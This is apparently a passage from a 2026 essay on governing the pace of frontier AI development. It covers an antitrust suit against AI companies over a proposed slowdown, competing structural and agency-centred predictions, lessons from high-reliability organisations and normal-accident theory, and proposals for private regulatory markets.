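Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the work did not need to wait for one.

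According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask the government for regulation. They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. If they win, the companies will lack the legal freedom to organise that Ostrom's villagers had. However, the cases differ because Törbel's farmers made rules about their own cows and bore most of the costs themselves, whereas a pact between AI companies could also protect their profits at their customers' expense.

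In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how quickly AI could help build its successors, by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could do such work. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day wait to itself. Olson would roughly expect this difference, since a longer wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must wait too.

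Amodei also argues that one company can improve the others, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible control loop, though the evidence is his own experience. It should work best for practices that attract staff without greatly reducing a company's lead.

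Others distrust the industry's motives. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that AI companies may want rules that keep out new competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

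### What the two readings predicted

A structural reading predicts that companies will ask for common rules but do little alone, and that fear of rivals will make governments reluctant to act too. An agency-centred reading such as Jedlička's predicts that public alarm will create new coalitions and that some governments will act sooner than others.

| | Structural prediction | Agency-centred prediction | By early December 2026 |
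|---|---|---|---|
| Companies acting alone | Brief or inexpensive restraint | Leaders' convictions lead to real restraint | Anthropic adopted a 14-day limit; OpenAI paused training after security breaches |
| Companies acting together | No agreement that binds them | Shared alarm makes an agreement possible | Leaders publicly supported a slowdown, and subscribers sued |
| Governments | Competition keeps rules weak | Campaigns win rules in some places first | States passed transparency laws; Congress passed none of its major bills |

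President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described federal consensus that year as almost unimaginable. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. On a single day around the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked again for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

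States did more. California, New York and Illinois passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support, though Amodei wrote in June that transparency was no longer enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California chooses to carry out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. This divergence within one country fits Jedlička's view.

The federal government also showed that it could intervene quickly. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. These interventions are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can interrupt the process, but the government acted with few published rules and later let Anthropic restore access.

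The structural reading has predicted the companies' behaviour better so far. The alarm of 2026 also does not meet Jedlička's own definition of a social singularity, because it has not yet clearly redirected AI development. But it is too early to dismiss his view, because political responses can be slow. Britain's Parliament passed its first factory law three decades before it passed one with inspectors, and the Democrats will not take control of both houses of Congress until January 2027.

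### Processes that protect people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte studied several, including American aircraft carriers. Sailors leave a carrier every few years, so crews train constantly. Even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see a hazard. When a sailor on one carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, officers sent the airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The officers commended him the next day.

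The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees (complexity), and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but an indicator light misled the operators into thinking it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. More safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity. Critch suggests that tight coupling can itself be a robust agent-agnostic process, since engineers often fix the problems it causes by coupling the system more tightly.

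In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm triggered an order at a Wisconsin airfield to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan thought such near misses supported Perrow's theory, although a defender of high-reliability theory can point out that the officer did stop the planes. He needed time to reach the runway, which an automatic response like the one in Critch's "flash war" might not have allowed.

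Aircraft carrier crews can also take the time to search for a lost tool without losing customers to a less careful rival. An AI company that copied their routines could lose customers this way, so it might need rules that made its competitors adopt the same routines.

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed one way to supply such rules in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set target results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Critch counts this as a beneficial process because competition would help oversight keep up with the technology.

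However, regulators could also compete by being lenient. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar problem with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. The researchers randomly assigned some factories to a new system, in which auditors had no say over which factories they inspected, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Clark and Hadfield's plan relies on governments to check the regulators and withdraw licences from bad ones. The Gujarat results suggest that governments should also consider who chooses and pays the regulators.

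### Changing agents, rules or the balance of power

An agent-focused reformer would appoint more cautious leaders, train AI systems to refuse harmful orders and protect employees who report dangers. These changes can help quickly where a few people make the decisions. Altman said the July security breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and Fortune reported another pause in September. But if competition is strong, a company that holds back for long will lose business to others.

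Critch's structural remedy is to change the rules for all competitors at once. Olson's theory suggests penalizing those who stay out of an agreement, and Ostrom's suggests setting limits that participants can check. For AI, this might mean having outsiders inspect large training runs and penalizing companies that conceal them.

Polanyi and Jedlička draw attention to the balance of power, because someone has to win these rules and then defend them. Reformers who agree might strengthen unions, limit corporate political spending or give the public a say in how companies use AI. These measures are easier to win while employers and governments still depend on people's work.

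In the model above, a rule that restrains competition lowers *c*, while better organisation raises *k*. Suppose *c* starts at 3, which is too high for people to stop automation when *k* is 10, and a ten-year law lowers it to 2. If the law then lapses and *c* returns to 3, people will again be unable to stop automation unless they have used the ten years to raise *k* above 12.
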